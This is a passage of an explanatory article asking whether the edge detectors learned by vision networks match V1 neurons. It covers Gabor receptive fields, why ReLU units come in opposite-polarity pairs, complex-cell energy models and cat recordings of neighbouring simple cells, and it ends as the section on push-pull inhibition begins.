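# Do the edge detectors learned by vision networks match neurons in the visual cortex?

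## Edge detectors, polarity and neural tuning

A vertical edge in an image is a straight boundary between a light side and a dark side, and its polarity is which side is light. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes) respond strongly to edges at one orientation and hardly at all to edges at another. Networks trained to recognise objects in photographs learn similar-looking edge detectors in their first layer, many of which come in pairs that are negatives of each other.

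Suppose an experimenter flashes a vertical edge on a screen with its light side on the left, then flashes the reverse edge in the same place. A simple cell, one of the two main types of V1 neuron, fires at the first edge if light excites it on the left of the boundary and dark excites it on the right. It stays silent while the second edge is on. A complex cell, the other main type, fires at both edges on the textbook account, and still fires if the edge moves a little sideways. A network unit that has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and that sets negative results to zero, outputs a positive number for the first edge and zero for the second. Like the simple cell, it responds to only one of the two edges, so signaling the reversed edge requires another cell or unit.

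### Simple and complex cells

The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where a stimulus can change the neuron's firing. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, mapped these fields in anaesthetised cats by projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of their 303 cortical cells as simple. A simple cell's field had separate excitatory (ON) and inhibitory (OFF) regions. Light on an ON region raised the firing rate. Light on an OFF region suppressed firing, and the cell then discharged when the light went off. Lighting more of one region strengthened the response, but lighting both kinds at once cancelled it, so diffuse light had little or no effect. A map of the regions was usually enough to predict, at least qualitatively, how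 the cell would respond to a stimulus of any shape.

Straight, parallel boundaries separated the regions and gave the cell its orientation. For cells with a narrow central strip, turning a slit of light by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly. Seventeen cells had two regions side by side, and their best stationary stimulus was an edge lying exactly on the boundary. Others had a central strip with a flank on each side. Of those with symmetrical flanks, 23 had an excitatory centre and 17 an inhibitory one. Bar-shaped fields of both signs therefore appeared in this early survey, but the counts don't show whether a particular cell has a counterpart with the same orientation, width and position and the opposite sign.

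The remaining 70 cells were complex. Their responses depended just as much on orientation but far less on position within the field, and small spots of light produced either no response or a mixture of ON and OFF responses throughout the field. One complex cell that Hubel and Wiesel describe gave ON responses to a vertical edge with light on its left, anywhere in a region about 16 degrees long, and OFF responses when the light was on the right. Because this cell distinguished the two polarities, it does not fully fit the later definition of a complex cell as one that responds to an edge of either polarity over a range of positions.

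### A weighted sum and a threshold

The standard model of a simple cell has two steps, which Carandini (2006), in *What simple and complex cells compute*, sets out in a short review. The cell first takes a weighted sum of the light intensities in the image, with the receptive field supplying the weights. A threshold then removes everything below a certain level:

$$r = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i - T\right)$$

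Here $x_i$ is the intensity at point $i$, measured from the background grey, $w_i$ is the weight at that point (positive in an ON region, negative in an OFF region), $T$ is the threshold and $r$ is the firing rate. The estimated threshold for one recorded cell was 8 spikes per second, so a sum of 12 would give a firing rate of 4 spikes per second. Reversing the polarity of the stimulus flips the sign of every $x_i$, so the sum becomes −12. A blank screen gives a sum of 0. Both sums are below the threshold, so the cell is silent in both cases and the difference between the two stimuli is lost.

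Carandini's numbers come from 1978 experiments by Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst, reported in *Spatial summation in the receptive fields of simple cells*. They drifted gratings (stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave) across the receptive fields of 47 simple cells in cats. Thirty-two of the cells behaved as if they added up light linearly, apart from the cut-off at zero. The other 15 departed further from linearity. Even for the 32 cells, comparing responses to gratings with maps of the field required a free scaling factor, because a cell's responsiveness depends on the contrast around it. Later models also divide the response by a measure of local contrast. The two-step model is therefore a good first approximation for about two thirds of that sample.

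### The Gabor function and its phase

A Gabor function is a sine wave under a bell-shaped envelope. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, found that it describes the fields of simple cells in macaque V1 well, as earlier work had found in cats. In two dimensions it reads

$$g(x,y) = A\,\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(360^\circ\,\frac{x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

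$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position relative to the centre of the field, and

- $A$ is the amplitude, the overall strength of the weights;
- $\theta$ is the orientation (at 0° the stripes are vertical);
- $\lambda$ is the wavelength, the width of one light stripe plus one dark stripe;
- $\sigma$ is the width of the envelope;
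- $\gamma$ is the aspect ratio, which makes the field long or short along its stripes;
- $\varphi$ is the phase, the position of the wave within the envelope.

Polarity depends on the phase. Since $\cos(\alpha+180^\circ) = -\cos\alpha$ for every angle $\alpha$, and the envelope does not contain $\varphi$, adding 180° to the phase turns $g$ into $-g$. Every ON region becomes an OFF region of the same shape in the same place, and nothing else changes. Two cells or units related in this way, at least approximately, form an opposite-polarity pair; physiologists say anti-phase pair. With vertical stripes, four phases serve as landmarks:

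| Phase | Layout of the field | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | light bar between dark flanks | even |
| 90° | light left, dark right | odd |
| 180° | dark bar between light flanks | even |
| 270° | dark left, light right | odd |

An even field is symmetric about its centre line and suits a bar, while an odd field changes sign across that line and suits an edge. People loosely call both edge detectors. The opposite-polarity pairs in the table are 0° with 180° and 90° with 270°, and two fields 90° apart form a quadrature pair. Flipping a field left to right produces its negative only if the field is odd. An even field doesn't change when flipped, so a light-bar detector is its own mirror image.

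Movshon and colleagues sorted the receptive fields of their simple cells by symmetry and counted 53 odd and 32 even. They warned that this division might be somewhat artificial, because intermediate fields certainly exist.

The usual model of a complex cell also relies on phase. In Carandini's illustration, four linear subunits have the same orientation and phases 90° apart, and the cell sums their outputs after each passes through its own threshold. A bright bar that strongly drives one subunit pushes the subunit with the opposite phase far below threshold and barely affects the other two. Replacing it with a dark bar drives the opposite subunit instead, so the total stays much the same. The model therefore includes pairs of subunits with opposite polarity. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the subunits are simple cells, which would mean that cortex contains such pairs. But Martinez and Alonso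 (2003) report that later experiments and models offer serious alternatives to this two-stage scheme, so complex cells are at best indirect evidence for pairs of simple cells.

### Units in a convolutional network

The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights (for colour images, one grid each for red, green and blue). The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It repeats this at each position until the filter has covered the image. A unit here is one filter applied across the whole image, whereas a V1 neuron responds to a single small region. A unit should therefore be compared with a family of V1 neurons whose receptive fields have the same shape but lie at different places.

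Many networks then apply the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output at each position is $\max(0, \sum_i w_i x_i + b)$. When the bias $b$ equals $-T$, this is the same formula as the standard model of a simple cell.

A simple edge detector is a filter three pixels high and two wide, with weights of +1 in the left column, −1 in the right column and no bias. If light pixels are 1 and dark pixels are 0, an edge with light on the left gives 3. The reversed edge gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, and a uniform patch also gives 0, so the output can't distinguish these two. A second filter with the signs flipped gives 0, 3 and 0 for the same three patches, and the two outputs together distinguish all three. Theoretical accounts of why such pairs arise start from the information lost when the ReLU sets negative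 values to 0.

The first-layer weights of a trained network, displayed as small images, show each unit's receptive field exactly, except for the bias and the rectification. (This works only in the first layer, because deeper weights apply to the outputs of other units and not to pixels.) Experimenters cannot read a V1 neuron's receptive field this way, because the retina, a relay in the thalamus and many synapses lie between the image and the cell. They have to present stimuli and work backwards from the spikes. Hubel and Wiesel did this by hand, and Movshon and colleagues had a computer flash thin bars at adjacent positions across the field. Jones and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spatial structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, mapped fields in two dimensions by developing a version of reverse correlation, which roughly means averaging the stimuli that came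 just before each spike. They found that the regions where light excites a simple cell and the regions where dark excites it do not overlap, although earlier results with moving stimuli had suggested otherwise. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, points out that reconstructions of the full field from random patterns assume that the neuron is linear.

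The negative half of a neuron's receptive field is harder to measure than the positive half. Cortical cells often have almost no resting discharge, and a silent cell can't fire any less. When a grating produced no spikes on arrival but a burst on removal, Movshon and colleagues plotted the burst as a negative response, assuming that an inhibition they could not see had accompanied the grating's arrival. Researchers can read a negative weight directly from a network's filter, but they usually have to infer an OFF region in a simple cell from its response when light is removed or a dark stimulus appears. Comparisons of polarity between networks and cortex therefore rely on better data for the networks.

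### Four meanings of "match"

A claim that a network "matches" V1 can rest on four different findings. The most familiar is visual resemblance. A filter and a receptive field are both striped patches that a Gabor function fits. This compares one filter with one cell at a time, so it doesn't show how many filters have no counterpart in cortex or how many cells have none in the network.

A second kind of match is between populations. A tuning curve plots response against one property of the stimulus, such as orientation, and the peaks and widths of these curves vary across a population, as do phases. If every filter in a network were odd, each might resemble some V1 cell, but the network would not match the 53 odd and 32 even fields that Movshon and colleagues counted. Matching those proportions would not show that the fields come in pairs, since a population can contain as many light-left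 as dark-left fields without any two of them sharing the same orientation, wavelength and position.

Researchers may instead test whether units predict neurons' recorded responses to images. They often use a weighted sum of many units, which can respond in ways that no single unit does. For example, if two units have opposite polarity and no biases, and the first filter's sum is $z$, their outputs are $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$. The difference between these outputs is $z$, the full linear response, including its negative half. Their sum is $|z|$, which is the same for both polarities, as a complex cell's response is supposed to be. A network with no complex-like units could therefore predict some of a complex cell's behavior.

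In the most demanding sense of "match", the network and the cortex produce the response by the same mechanism. Carandini separates what the visual system computes from how it does so, and the 1978 experiments show why the separation matters. Simple cells passed tests of linear summation across space, so physiologists concluded that every stage from the eye to V1 must be linear. The data were good, but it took physiologists about three decades to see that this conclusion did not follow from them. Carandini simulated a cell that adds up strongly distorted inputs from the thalamus, and it passes the same spatial test, though it would fail any test of linearity over time.

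Does V1 contain pairs of simple cells whose receptive fields match in orientation, wavelength, size and position but differ by about 180° in phase, and are such pairs as common there as in trained networks? If so, the similarity would extend from individual filters to the makeup of the population. Showing that a unit and a neuron compute the same thing would still require evidence about prediction and mechanism.

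## Why units that cannot go negative come in opposite pairs

Rectification removes the negative half of a filter's response, but an opposite-polarity pair of units can carry the whole response between them. Write $[x]_+$ for $\max(0,x)$. Then for every number $x$

$$x = [x]_+ - [-x]_+$$

At most one of the two units is active at a time, and a later stage recovers $x$ by subtracting one output from the other.

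Physiologists used this argument well before vision networks adopted the ReLU. Heeger (1993), in *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators*, notes that a neuron with a high resting rate could signal positive and negative values by firing above or below that rate. Simple cells fire too little at rest to do this, so he assigns the positive part to one cell and the negative part to a complementary cell, whose inhibitory subregions coincide with the first cell's excitatory ones. Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon (1996), in *Computational models of cortical visual processing*, call this the typical interpretation of the linear model. In both papers, the complementary cell is a modelling assumption.

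Another argument for opposite pairs is that they use fewer spikes. Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory systems transmit as much information as they can with limited resources, such as spikes. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. A single cell would need a resting rate of 10 spikes per second to cover that range, and its average rate would also be 10. Two rectified cells average 2.5 each, or 5 together. The saving is larger when $x$ is usually close to zero, as the output of an edge filter is for most patches of a natural image. If the size of $x$ averages 1, the pair averages one spike per second in total, while the single cell still averages 10. However, the pair requires a second cell, which is silent at least half the time.

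The same reasoning applies to the ON and OFF cells of the retina and thalamus, which signal light and dark in separate channels. In the model of Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon, the excitatory centre of a simple cell adds the responses of ON cells and subtracts those of OFF cells at the same place, and the inhibitory flanks do the reverse. The subtraction restores the signed contrast at each point, so the simple cell can sum it linearly. But the simple cell then rectifies its output, so there is again reason for it to have an opposite partner in V1.

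### What a layer of pairs preserves

Shang, Sohn and colleagues noticed opposite pairs among the first-layer filters of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier (*Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, 2016). They conjectured that the network learns both filters in a pair because the ReLU erases half of what each one measures. Their alternative, the concatenated ReLU (CReLU), outputs both $[z]_+$ and $[-z]_+$ for every filter response $z$, which gives each filter a built-in negative.

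They also proved how much of an image such a layer retains. Let the columns of a matrix $W$ be the filters at all their positions, so that $W^{T}x$ lists every linear response to the image $x$. Then

$$x' = (W^{T})^{\dagger}\left([W^{T}x]_+ - [-W^{T}x]_+\right)$$

The subtraction recovers $W^{T}x$. The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. $x'$ is the part of the image that weighted sums of the filters can reproduce. The remainder produces zero response in every filter, so it would be lost even without rectification. Shang and colleagues applied this method to features from the first four layers of a trained CReLU network and got reasonable reconstructions without further training. Layers that also keep only the largest response in each neighbourhood (max-pooling) need extra assumptions about the image.

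For example, if a single filter has weights $(1, -1)$ and the two-pixel input is $(0.2, 0.9)$, the linear response is −0.7. The pair outputs 0 and 0.7, and the formula returns $(-0.35, 0.35)$. This preserves the difference between the pixels, including its sign, but not their average of 0.55, because the filter's response doesn't depend on the average.

*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same split to analyse a layer of paired filters as though its units could take either sign. Pairs are therefore sufficient, and Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues worked out when they are necessary in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020). A ReLU layer with $n$ inputs and no biases gives a different output for every input if and only if, for each input, the filters with a non-negative response span the input space, meaning that weighted sums of them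 can produce any input. Spanning takes at least $n$ filters. Reversing the sign of an input to which no filter responds with exactly zero makes the active filters inactive and the inactive ones active. Both groups must therefore contain at least $n$ filters, so the layer needs at least $2n$ units.

With exactly $2n$ units, the filters must form $n$ opposite pairs. For two inputs, the four filters can be drawn as arrows from a common point. Any line through that point that touches no arrow must leave two arrows on each side. If the line turns past one arrow, one side will be left with a single arrow unless another arrow crosses over at the same moment, which happens only if the two point in exactly opposite directions. The paired filters may differ in length, so a test for pairing should compare their shapes and ignore their overall strength.

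This requirement is strict, and trained networks and brains probably don't have to meet it. Puthawala and colleagues point out that a layer that fails it can still give a different output for every input within a restricted set. Natural images are such a set, a tiny fraction of possible pixel patterns. Training also rewards a classifier for correct labels rather than for preserving its input, so the classifier may discard polarity wherever polarity doesn't help. The conjecture by Shang and colleagues that a network needs both filters likewise applies only when both signs contribute to the network's representation.

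Thresholds weaken the guarantee further. In the theorem, a unit with a negative bias does not count toward the guarantee, because it stays silent when inputs are faint. The same is true of a simple cell with a firing threshold. If Carandini's example cell had a partner with the same threshold of 8 spikes per second, both would be silent for any sum between −8 and 8. The pair would preserve the polarity of strong edges but lose weak edges.

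### Four phases make a complex cell

Opposite pairs also help when the aim is to ignore polarity. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, wanted a unit whose response to a moving pattern stayed steady as the pattern passed over it. They took two linear filters in quadrature, squared both outputs and added them. Suppose the part of the image that the filters pick up has amplitude $a$ and phase $\theta$. The two outputs are then $a\cos\theta$ and $a\sin\theta$, and

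$$(a\cos\theta)^2 + (a\sin\theta)^2 = a^2$$

The sum does not depend on phase. Reversing an edge's polarity only adds 180° to the phase, so a light–dark edge and a dark–light edge moving in the same direction give the same sum. Adelson and Bergen called this sum an energy and noted that many direction-selective complex cells behave this way. The filters in their model extend over time as well as space, but the arithmetic is the same for still images.

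The filters in this scheme have signed outputs, which simple cells cannot supply. Since one of $[x]_+$ and $[-x]_+$ is always zero, however,

$$x^2 = [x]_+^2 + [-x]_+^2$$

Two rectified cells can therefore replace each signed filter, so a quadrature pair becomes four cells spaced 90° apart in phase, as in Carandini's illustration of a complex cell. Each cell rectifies its input and then squares it, which Heeger calls half-squaring. For a pattern of amplitude 2 and phase 30°, half-squaring gives the following responses.

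| Phase of the filter | Linear response | Half-squared | Linear response, polarity reversed | Half-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.73 | 3 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 180° | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 3 |
| 270° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 4 | | 4 |

The opposite pairs remove the dependence on polarity, and squaring removes the remaining dependence on phase. If the four cells were rectified but not squared, their responses would sum to 2.73 for both polarities. But a pattern of the same amplitude would give 2 at phase 0° and 2.83 at 45°. A network that adds four ReLU units in 90° steps therefore gets a unit that responds equally to both polarities but is still somewhat sensitive to position.

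Heeger's 1993 model has 240 cells, arranged in such groups of four across four orientations, five spatial frequencies and three kinds of motion preference. In a step called normalization, the model divides each cell's half-squared response by the summed activity of a large pool. The grouping also keeps each group's sum constant when a grating drifts past. Heeger says he wanted a constant sum so that he could analyse the model mathematically. The exact 90° steps are thus a mathematical convenience, and the model's success in fitting recordings is not evidence that the cortex contains them.

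The evidence for half-squaring concerns single cells, and a cell can half-square its input whether or not any other cell has the opposite phase. *Half-squaring in responses of cat striate cells* (Heeger, 1992) reviews published recordings and concludes that they support both a linear first stage and a firing rate that depends on the square of that stage's output. According to Heeger's *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, the combination of linear simple cells and energy-type complex cells is not a complete explanation, which is why he introduced normalization.

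### Where the orientation comes from

Rectification gives a reason for a filter to have a negative. It gives no reason for the filter to be striped, since a random pattern of weights would need a partner just as much. The usual explanation for the stripes comes from the statistics of natural images. Sparse coding describes an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$ and looks for patterns that allow most of the coefficients $a_i$ to be close to zero. In a common form it minimises

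$$\left\| I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i \right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in reproducing the patch, and the second penalises many or large coefficients, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. On natural images the patterns become local, oriented and Gabor-like, roughly because photographs contain many long edges and one oriented pattern can account for many pixels of an edge. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, and on natural images it finds similar shapes. *Learning vector representation of local content and matrix representation of local motion* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes both methods as prominent models of V1 and credits them with explaining the Gabor-like fields of simple cells.

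Neither sparse coding nor ICA benefits from opposite pairs. In sparse coding, a pattern $\phi$ with coefficient −2 contributes exactly what $-\phi$ would contribute with coefficient 2, at the same penalty, so adding $-\phi$ to a set that already contains $\phi$ gains nothing. In ICA, the outputs of a filter and its negative completely determine each other, so they can't be independent.

If coefficients cannot be negative, the pattern for a light–dark edge can no longer describe a dark–light edge. Natural images contain both, so a non-negative version of sparse coding benefits from including patterns of both polarities at every orientation. The two sets need not be exact negatives of each other, because a dark–light pattern shifted one pixel to the side can be nearly as useful as an exact negative.

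Gao and colleagues' own model learns Gabor-like filters for a different reason, and these filters have quadrature partners but do not need opposite ones. The researchers trained signed linear filters on pairs of images related by small, known displacements. When the image shifts, a matrix must turn each group of filter outputs into the new outputs, much as a rotation moves the hand of a clock. The filters must also allow the image to be rebuilt, which Gao and colleagues found necessary for V1-like shapes to emerge. Quadrature partners are expected because describing a rotation takes two coordinates. An opposite partner would be redundant because a signed coordinate already covers both directions along its axis. Gao and colleagues interpret the outputs as simple cells and the squared length of a group as a complex cell. Taken literally, this interpretation requires splitting each signed output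 between two neurons.

### Predictions about pairing

If opposite filters are useful because of rectification, then whether a filter has an opposite should depend on the operation that follows it. The table gives the output for linear responses of 3 and −3.

| Operation after the filter | Output for 3 | Output for −3 | What an opposite filter would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 0 | the size of negative responses |
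| CReLU | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | nothing |
| None | 3 | −3 | nothing |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | 3 | −0.03 | nothing in exact arithmetic |
| Absolute value | 3 | 3 | nothing |

Pairs should therefore be common in ReLU networks and disappear under CReLU, a comparison that Shang and colleagues made. The prediction is less clear for the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values but does not remove them. Puthawala and colleagues note that a leaky layer loses no information as long as its filters span the input space, but that recovering the input can become unstable when the slope is close to zero. At a slope of 0.01, −3 and −2 become −0.03 and −0.02, so a little noise would hide the difference and an opposite filter would still help. With the absolute value, an opposite filter gives exactly the same output as the original, so these networks should lack pairs even though they discard the sign.

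The vision transformer provides a test of whether rectification explains the opposite pairs. It cuts an image into square patches and multiplies each patch's pixels by a matrix of weights, the patch embedding. Each row of the matrix acts as a filter. In the standard design, no rectification directly follows, so the next stage can obtain the negative of any output by using a negative weight, without needing an opposite filter. If patch embeddings turned out to contain as many opposite pairs as the first layers of ReLU networks, rectification would be a poor explanation for the pairs in either.

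Pairing should also vary within a network. Mallat, Zhang and Rochette (2018) observe in *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* that a filter averaging non-negative pixels never produces a negative number. The ReLU therefore leaves its output unchanged, and the filter needs no opposite partner. However, many training procedures first subtract the average brightness from the images, and then the filter's output can be negative. Deeper layers usually receive the non-negative outputs of earlier units, so they have to distinguish only non-negative inputs, and fewer than $2n$ units may be enough. Puthawala and colleagues warn that some normalization steps between layers make some inputs negative again.

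Opposite pairs of vertical bar filters would support the rectification account better than opposite pairs of vertical edge filters, because training often includes randomly flipping images left to right. Flipping makes light-left and light-right edges equally useful for recognising objects, whether or not the network benefits from preserving sign. But it leaves a vertical light bar unchanged, so it would not explain why a network also learned the matching dark bar.

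### Covering both polarities without exact pairs

Mallat and colleagues describe a rectifier as a filter on phase. For a filter of phase $\alpha$ and a local pattern of amplitude $a$ and phase $\theta$, the output is

$$a\,\max(0, \cos(\alpha-\theta))$$

so the unit responds to every pattern within 90° of its own phase, which is half the circle. Amplitude and phase are two numbers. By the theorem of Puthawala and colleagues, units that differ only in phase preserve both numbers if at least two units with different, non-opposite phases respond to every pattern. Three phases are never enough. Four suffice only as two opposite pairs. But five phases in steps of 72° also work, and no two of them are opposite; the closest differ by 144°.

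For the pattern of amplitude 2 and phase 30°, the five outputs are 1.73, 1.49, 0, 0 and 0. When the polarity is reversed, they are 0, 0, 0.81, 1.99 and 0.42. Either set is enough to calculate the amplitude and phase. The sum of the five squared outputs also approximates a complex cell's response reasonably well, since it is 5.21 for the original polarity and 4.79 for the reversed one, a difference of about 9 percent.

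Larger populations can preserve the input in still more ways. Mallat and colleagues proved that an image can be recovered from the outputs of suitable filters with a full range of phases, and that small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the recovered image. Puthawala and colleagues studied filters with random weights, which are practically never opposite when there are many inputs. As the number of inputs grows, a random layer almost certainly preserves all the information in its input if it has at least 10.5 units per input, and almost certainly fails to if it has 3.3 or fewer. The theorem does not cover ratios in between.

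Exact pairs therefore keep the sign with the fewest units, two per input, and the case for them is strongest where units are scarce. If V1 has many cells for each fibre that reaches it from the thalamus, it could represent both polarities with phases spread across the full 360°. Finding light-left and dark-left cells at the same orientation would fit either arrangement. The phase differences between cells that share an orientation, wavelength and position are more informative. They should cluster near 180° if cells come in opposite pairs, and spread evenly if each cell's phase is independent of its neighbours'.

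## What recordings from visual cortex show

Physiologists have looked for opposite-polarity pairs mainly among neighbouring simple cells. One microelectrode often picks up spikes from two cells at once, and the spikes usually differ enough in size or shape to tell which cell fired. *Phase Relationships between Adjacent Simple Cells in the Visual Cortex* (Pollen and Ronner, 1981) compared neighbouring cells in the cat and reported that their phases tend to differ by 90° or 180°.

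Liu, Pollen and colleagues studied such pairs again in 1992, using the timing of spikes to test whether the cells influence each other. If cell B tends to fall silent just after cell A fires, A probably inhibits B. Most of the quadrature pairs showed neither an interaction nor a common input from the stage just before them. The anti-phase pairs inhibited each other relatively strongly. They proposed that each cell receives excitation from its own group of cells outside the cortex and inhibition from its anti-phase partner.

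This kind of timing evidence needs a control, because a stimulus that excites one cell of an anti-phase pair silences the other even if the two cells aren't connected. But if both reports are right, cat V1 contains something close to the groups of four phases that Heeger adopted for mathematical convenience.

### Mapping two neighbours at once

In 1999, DeAngelis, Ghose and colleagues tested the claim more strictly in *Functional Micro-Organization of Primary Visual Cortex*. They recorded from 45 pairs of neighbouring simple cells in 21 anaesthetised adult cats and 21 pairs in ten anaesthetised four-week-old kittens, mapping the receptive fields of both cells in each pair at the same time.

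The recordings used reverse correlation to map each neuron's receptive field. Small bright and dark bars flashed one after another, for about 40 milliseconds each, at random positions on a grid of typically 20 by 20 places. Suppose 200 bright bars and 200 dark bars appear at one position, and the neuron fires a total of 40 spikes 60 milliseconds after the bright bars and 10 spikes 60 milliseconds after the dark ones. The map then gets a positive value at that position, proportional to the difference of 30, and the position belongs to an ON region. If more spikes follow the dark bars, the value is negative and the position belongs to an OFF region. Because the order is random, the effects of bars at other positions average out. Repeating the count for other delays shows how the receptive field develops over time.

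To compare two maps $U$ and $V$, DeAngelis and colleagues calculated a similarity index:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\sum_s U(s)\,V(s)}{\sqrt{\sum_s U(s)^2\ \sum_s V(s)^2}}$$

The sum runs over every point $s$ in the map, which may cover space, time or both. Identical fields give 1, exact negatives give −1 and quadrature pairs give 0. The denominator removes differences in overall strength, so a cell that fires twice as much as its neighbour can still score 1.

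An index near 0 can also come from a difference in position. For example, a field with the values (1, 1, −1, −1, 0) at five neighbouring points has an index of −1 with its negative. Moved one point to the right, the field becomes (0, 1, 1, −1, −1), and its index with the original is only 0.25, although the two have the same shape and phase.

For the full maps, in two dimensions of space plus time, the median absolute value of the index was 0.22 in adult cats and 0.20 in kittens. No pair came near 1 or −1. Only 29 adult pairings and 4 from kittens had full maps, because the researchers mapped the others with long bars, in one spatial dimension. Phase differences alone would not produce values this low, although the result is often read as a sign that phase varies at random. For two Gabor functions that differ only in phase, the index is roughly the cosine of the phase difference. If every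 difference from 0° to 180° were equally likely, the median absolute value would be about 0.71. Differences in position, timing and preferred direction of motion, along with noise in the maps, must have lowered it.

When the fields were compared one dimension at a time, most pairs scored close to 1 or −1 along the length of the stripes and over time, so their profiles in these dimensions had nearly the same shape apart from sign. The scores across the stripes, where phase has its effect, were spread roughly evenly from −1 to 1. One pair scored 0.96 along the stripes, 0.97 over time and 0.33 across the stripes, and its index for the full map was 0.17.

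### How phase differs between neighbours

To find out which property was responsible, DeAngelis and colleagues fitted a Gabor-based model with 11 parameters to each cell. They then refitted each pair of neighbouring cells with one parameter forced to be the same for both, and measured how much the error grew. Sharing a phase raised the error by an average of 25.6 percent in adult cats and 14.3 percent in kittens. Sharing a position raised it by 14 and 6.7 percent. Most other parameters made little difference. Neighbouring cells therefore differed mainly in phase, while their preferred orientations were nearly the same. Neighbours were no more alike in phase than random pairs of the recorded cells.

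Some of the pairs were clearly anti-phase. In one pair from an adult cat, phase accounted for about 90 percent of the added error, and forcing the cells to share a phase nearly doubled the error of the fit. So cat V1 contains pairs of cells with at least approximately opposite polarity.

It is less clear whether neighbours favour a phase difference of 180°. Among the 31 pairings that also differed substantially in other properties, the phase differences were spread evenly between 0° and 180°. Of the other 35, which differed mainly in phase, 26 had differences between 90° and 180° and only 9 had smaller ones. A departure this large from an even spread would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. But there were no separate peaks at 90° and 180°, and several pairs had other differences, including some near 0°. DeAngelis and colleagues concluded that their results agree loosely with those of Pollen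 and Ronner, but that quadrature and anti-phase pairs are not distinct classes.

The way the researchers selected the 35 pairs may have contributed to the excess. A pair qualified if no property other than phase accounted for more than a fifth of the added error. When two cells have almost the same phase, phase adds hardly any error, so a slight difference in position or timing can easily exceed a fifth of the total and disqualify the pair. Pairs with small phase differences would then be missing from the 35 and overrepresented among the other 31. The 31 showed no such surplus, but a moderate one could go undetected in a sample that small.

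Selection matters for the earlier reports too, because the cells in a true anti-phase pair differ only in phase. DeAngelis and colleagues presented their fitting method as a rigorous way to check this. In one of their pairs, the two cells differed in phase by 120° through the left eye, but a shift in position made their ON regions overlap, and the index was 0.63. Through the right eye, the same cells differed by 159° and the index was −0.59, so they were similar through one eye and nearly opposite through the other. The index changed sign between the eyes in all three pairs that the team mapped through both, a difference that has no counterpart in a network that receives one image at a time.

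### What a sample of neighbours can reveal

Every cell could have a partner with the opposite phase even if the measured phase differences are spread evenly. According to DeAngelis and colleagues, an orientation column, a small block of cortex whose cells prefer the same orientation, holds thousands of cells with similar receptive field locations. If 1,000 of them formed 500 exact opposite pairs, with partners scattered at random through the column and the phases of the pairs spread evenly, 66 random pairings would have about a 6 percent chance of including any true partners. The phase differences in all the other pairings would be spread evenly. Recordings from neighbours can reveal pairing only if partners sit side by side or if the cells in a column use just a few phases.

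However, some cells would have opposite phases by chance, so finding a few such pairs is not evidence that cortex favors them. If phases are spread evenly and independently, one cell in twelve lies within 15° of being exactly opposite to any given cell. Among 100 cells matched in orientation, wavelength and position, each would have about eight of these near-opposites. A preference for pairing would produce more. The best hint of such an excess in these cat data is the 26 large phase differences against 9 small ones, but many of the 26 may be nearer 90° than 180°.

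Neighbouring cells may even tend towards the same phase. *Columnar organization of spatial phase in visual cortex* (2015) challenged the view that phase varies randomly from cell to cell. In cats, the mean phase difference between vertically aligned neurons was somewhat less than the 90° (a quarter of a cycle) expected by chance. Phase was still three times as diverse as orientation, but the average phase of a local group stayed similar through the depth of layer 4, which receives most of the input from the thalamus.

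This result concerns absolute phase, the position of the light and dark regions in the visual field. DeAngelis and colleagues measured relative phase, the position of those regions within the cell's own receptive field. Two cells with different relative phases can still have OFF regions in the same location if their receptive fields are slightly offset, so both results can be true in the same cortex. Both phases matter for an opposite-polarity pair, because one cell must be excited by light exactly where the other is excited by dark.

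In tree shrews, the OFF (dark-preferring) subregions of cells in one part of V1 cluster in a small patch of the visual field, while the ON (light-preferring) subregions scatter more widely around it. The combined receptive field of a column therefore has an OFF centre with ON flanks. A cell with an OFF centre would then have few neighbours with an ON centre at the same spot.

V1 is also divided into patches dominated by either ON (light) or OFF (dark) responses. *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex* (2022) describes these patches in mice and cites earlier reports of them in mink, ferrets, cats and monkeys. If a light-dominated cell and its dark-dominated counterpart lie in different patches, an electrode that records only close neighbours will usually miss one of them.

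### Push-pull inhibition

Recordings from inside cells provide better evidence that opposite polarities are connected. They measure the voltage across the cell's membrane, which inhibition changes even when the cell isn't spiking.

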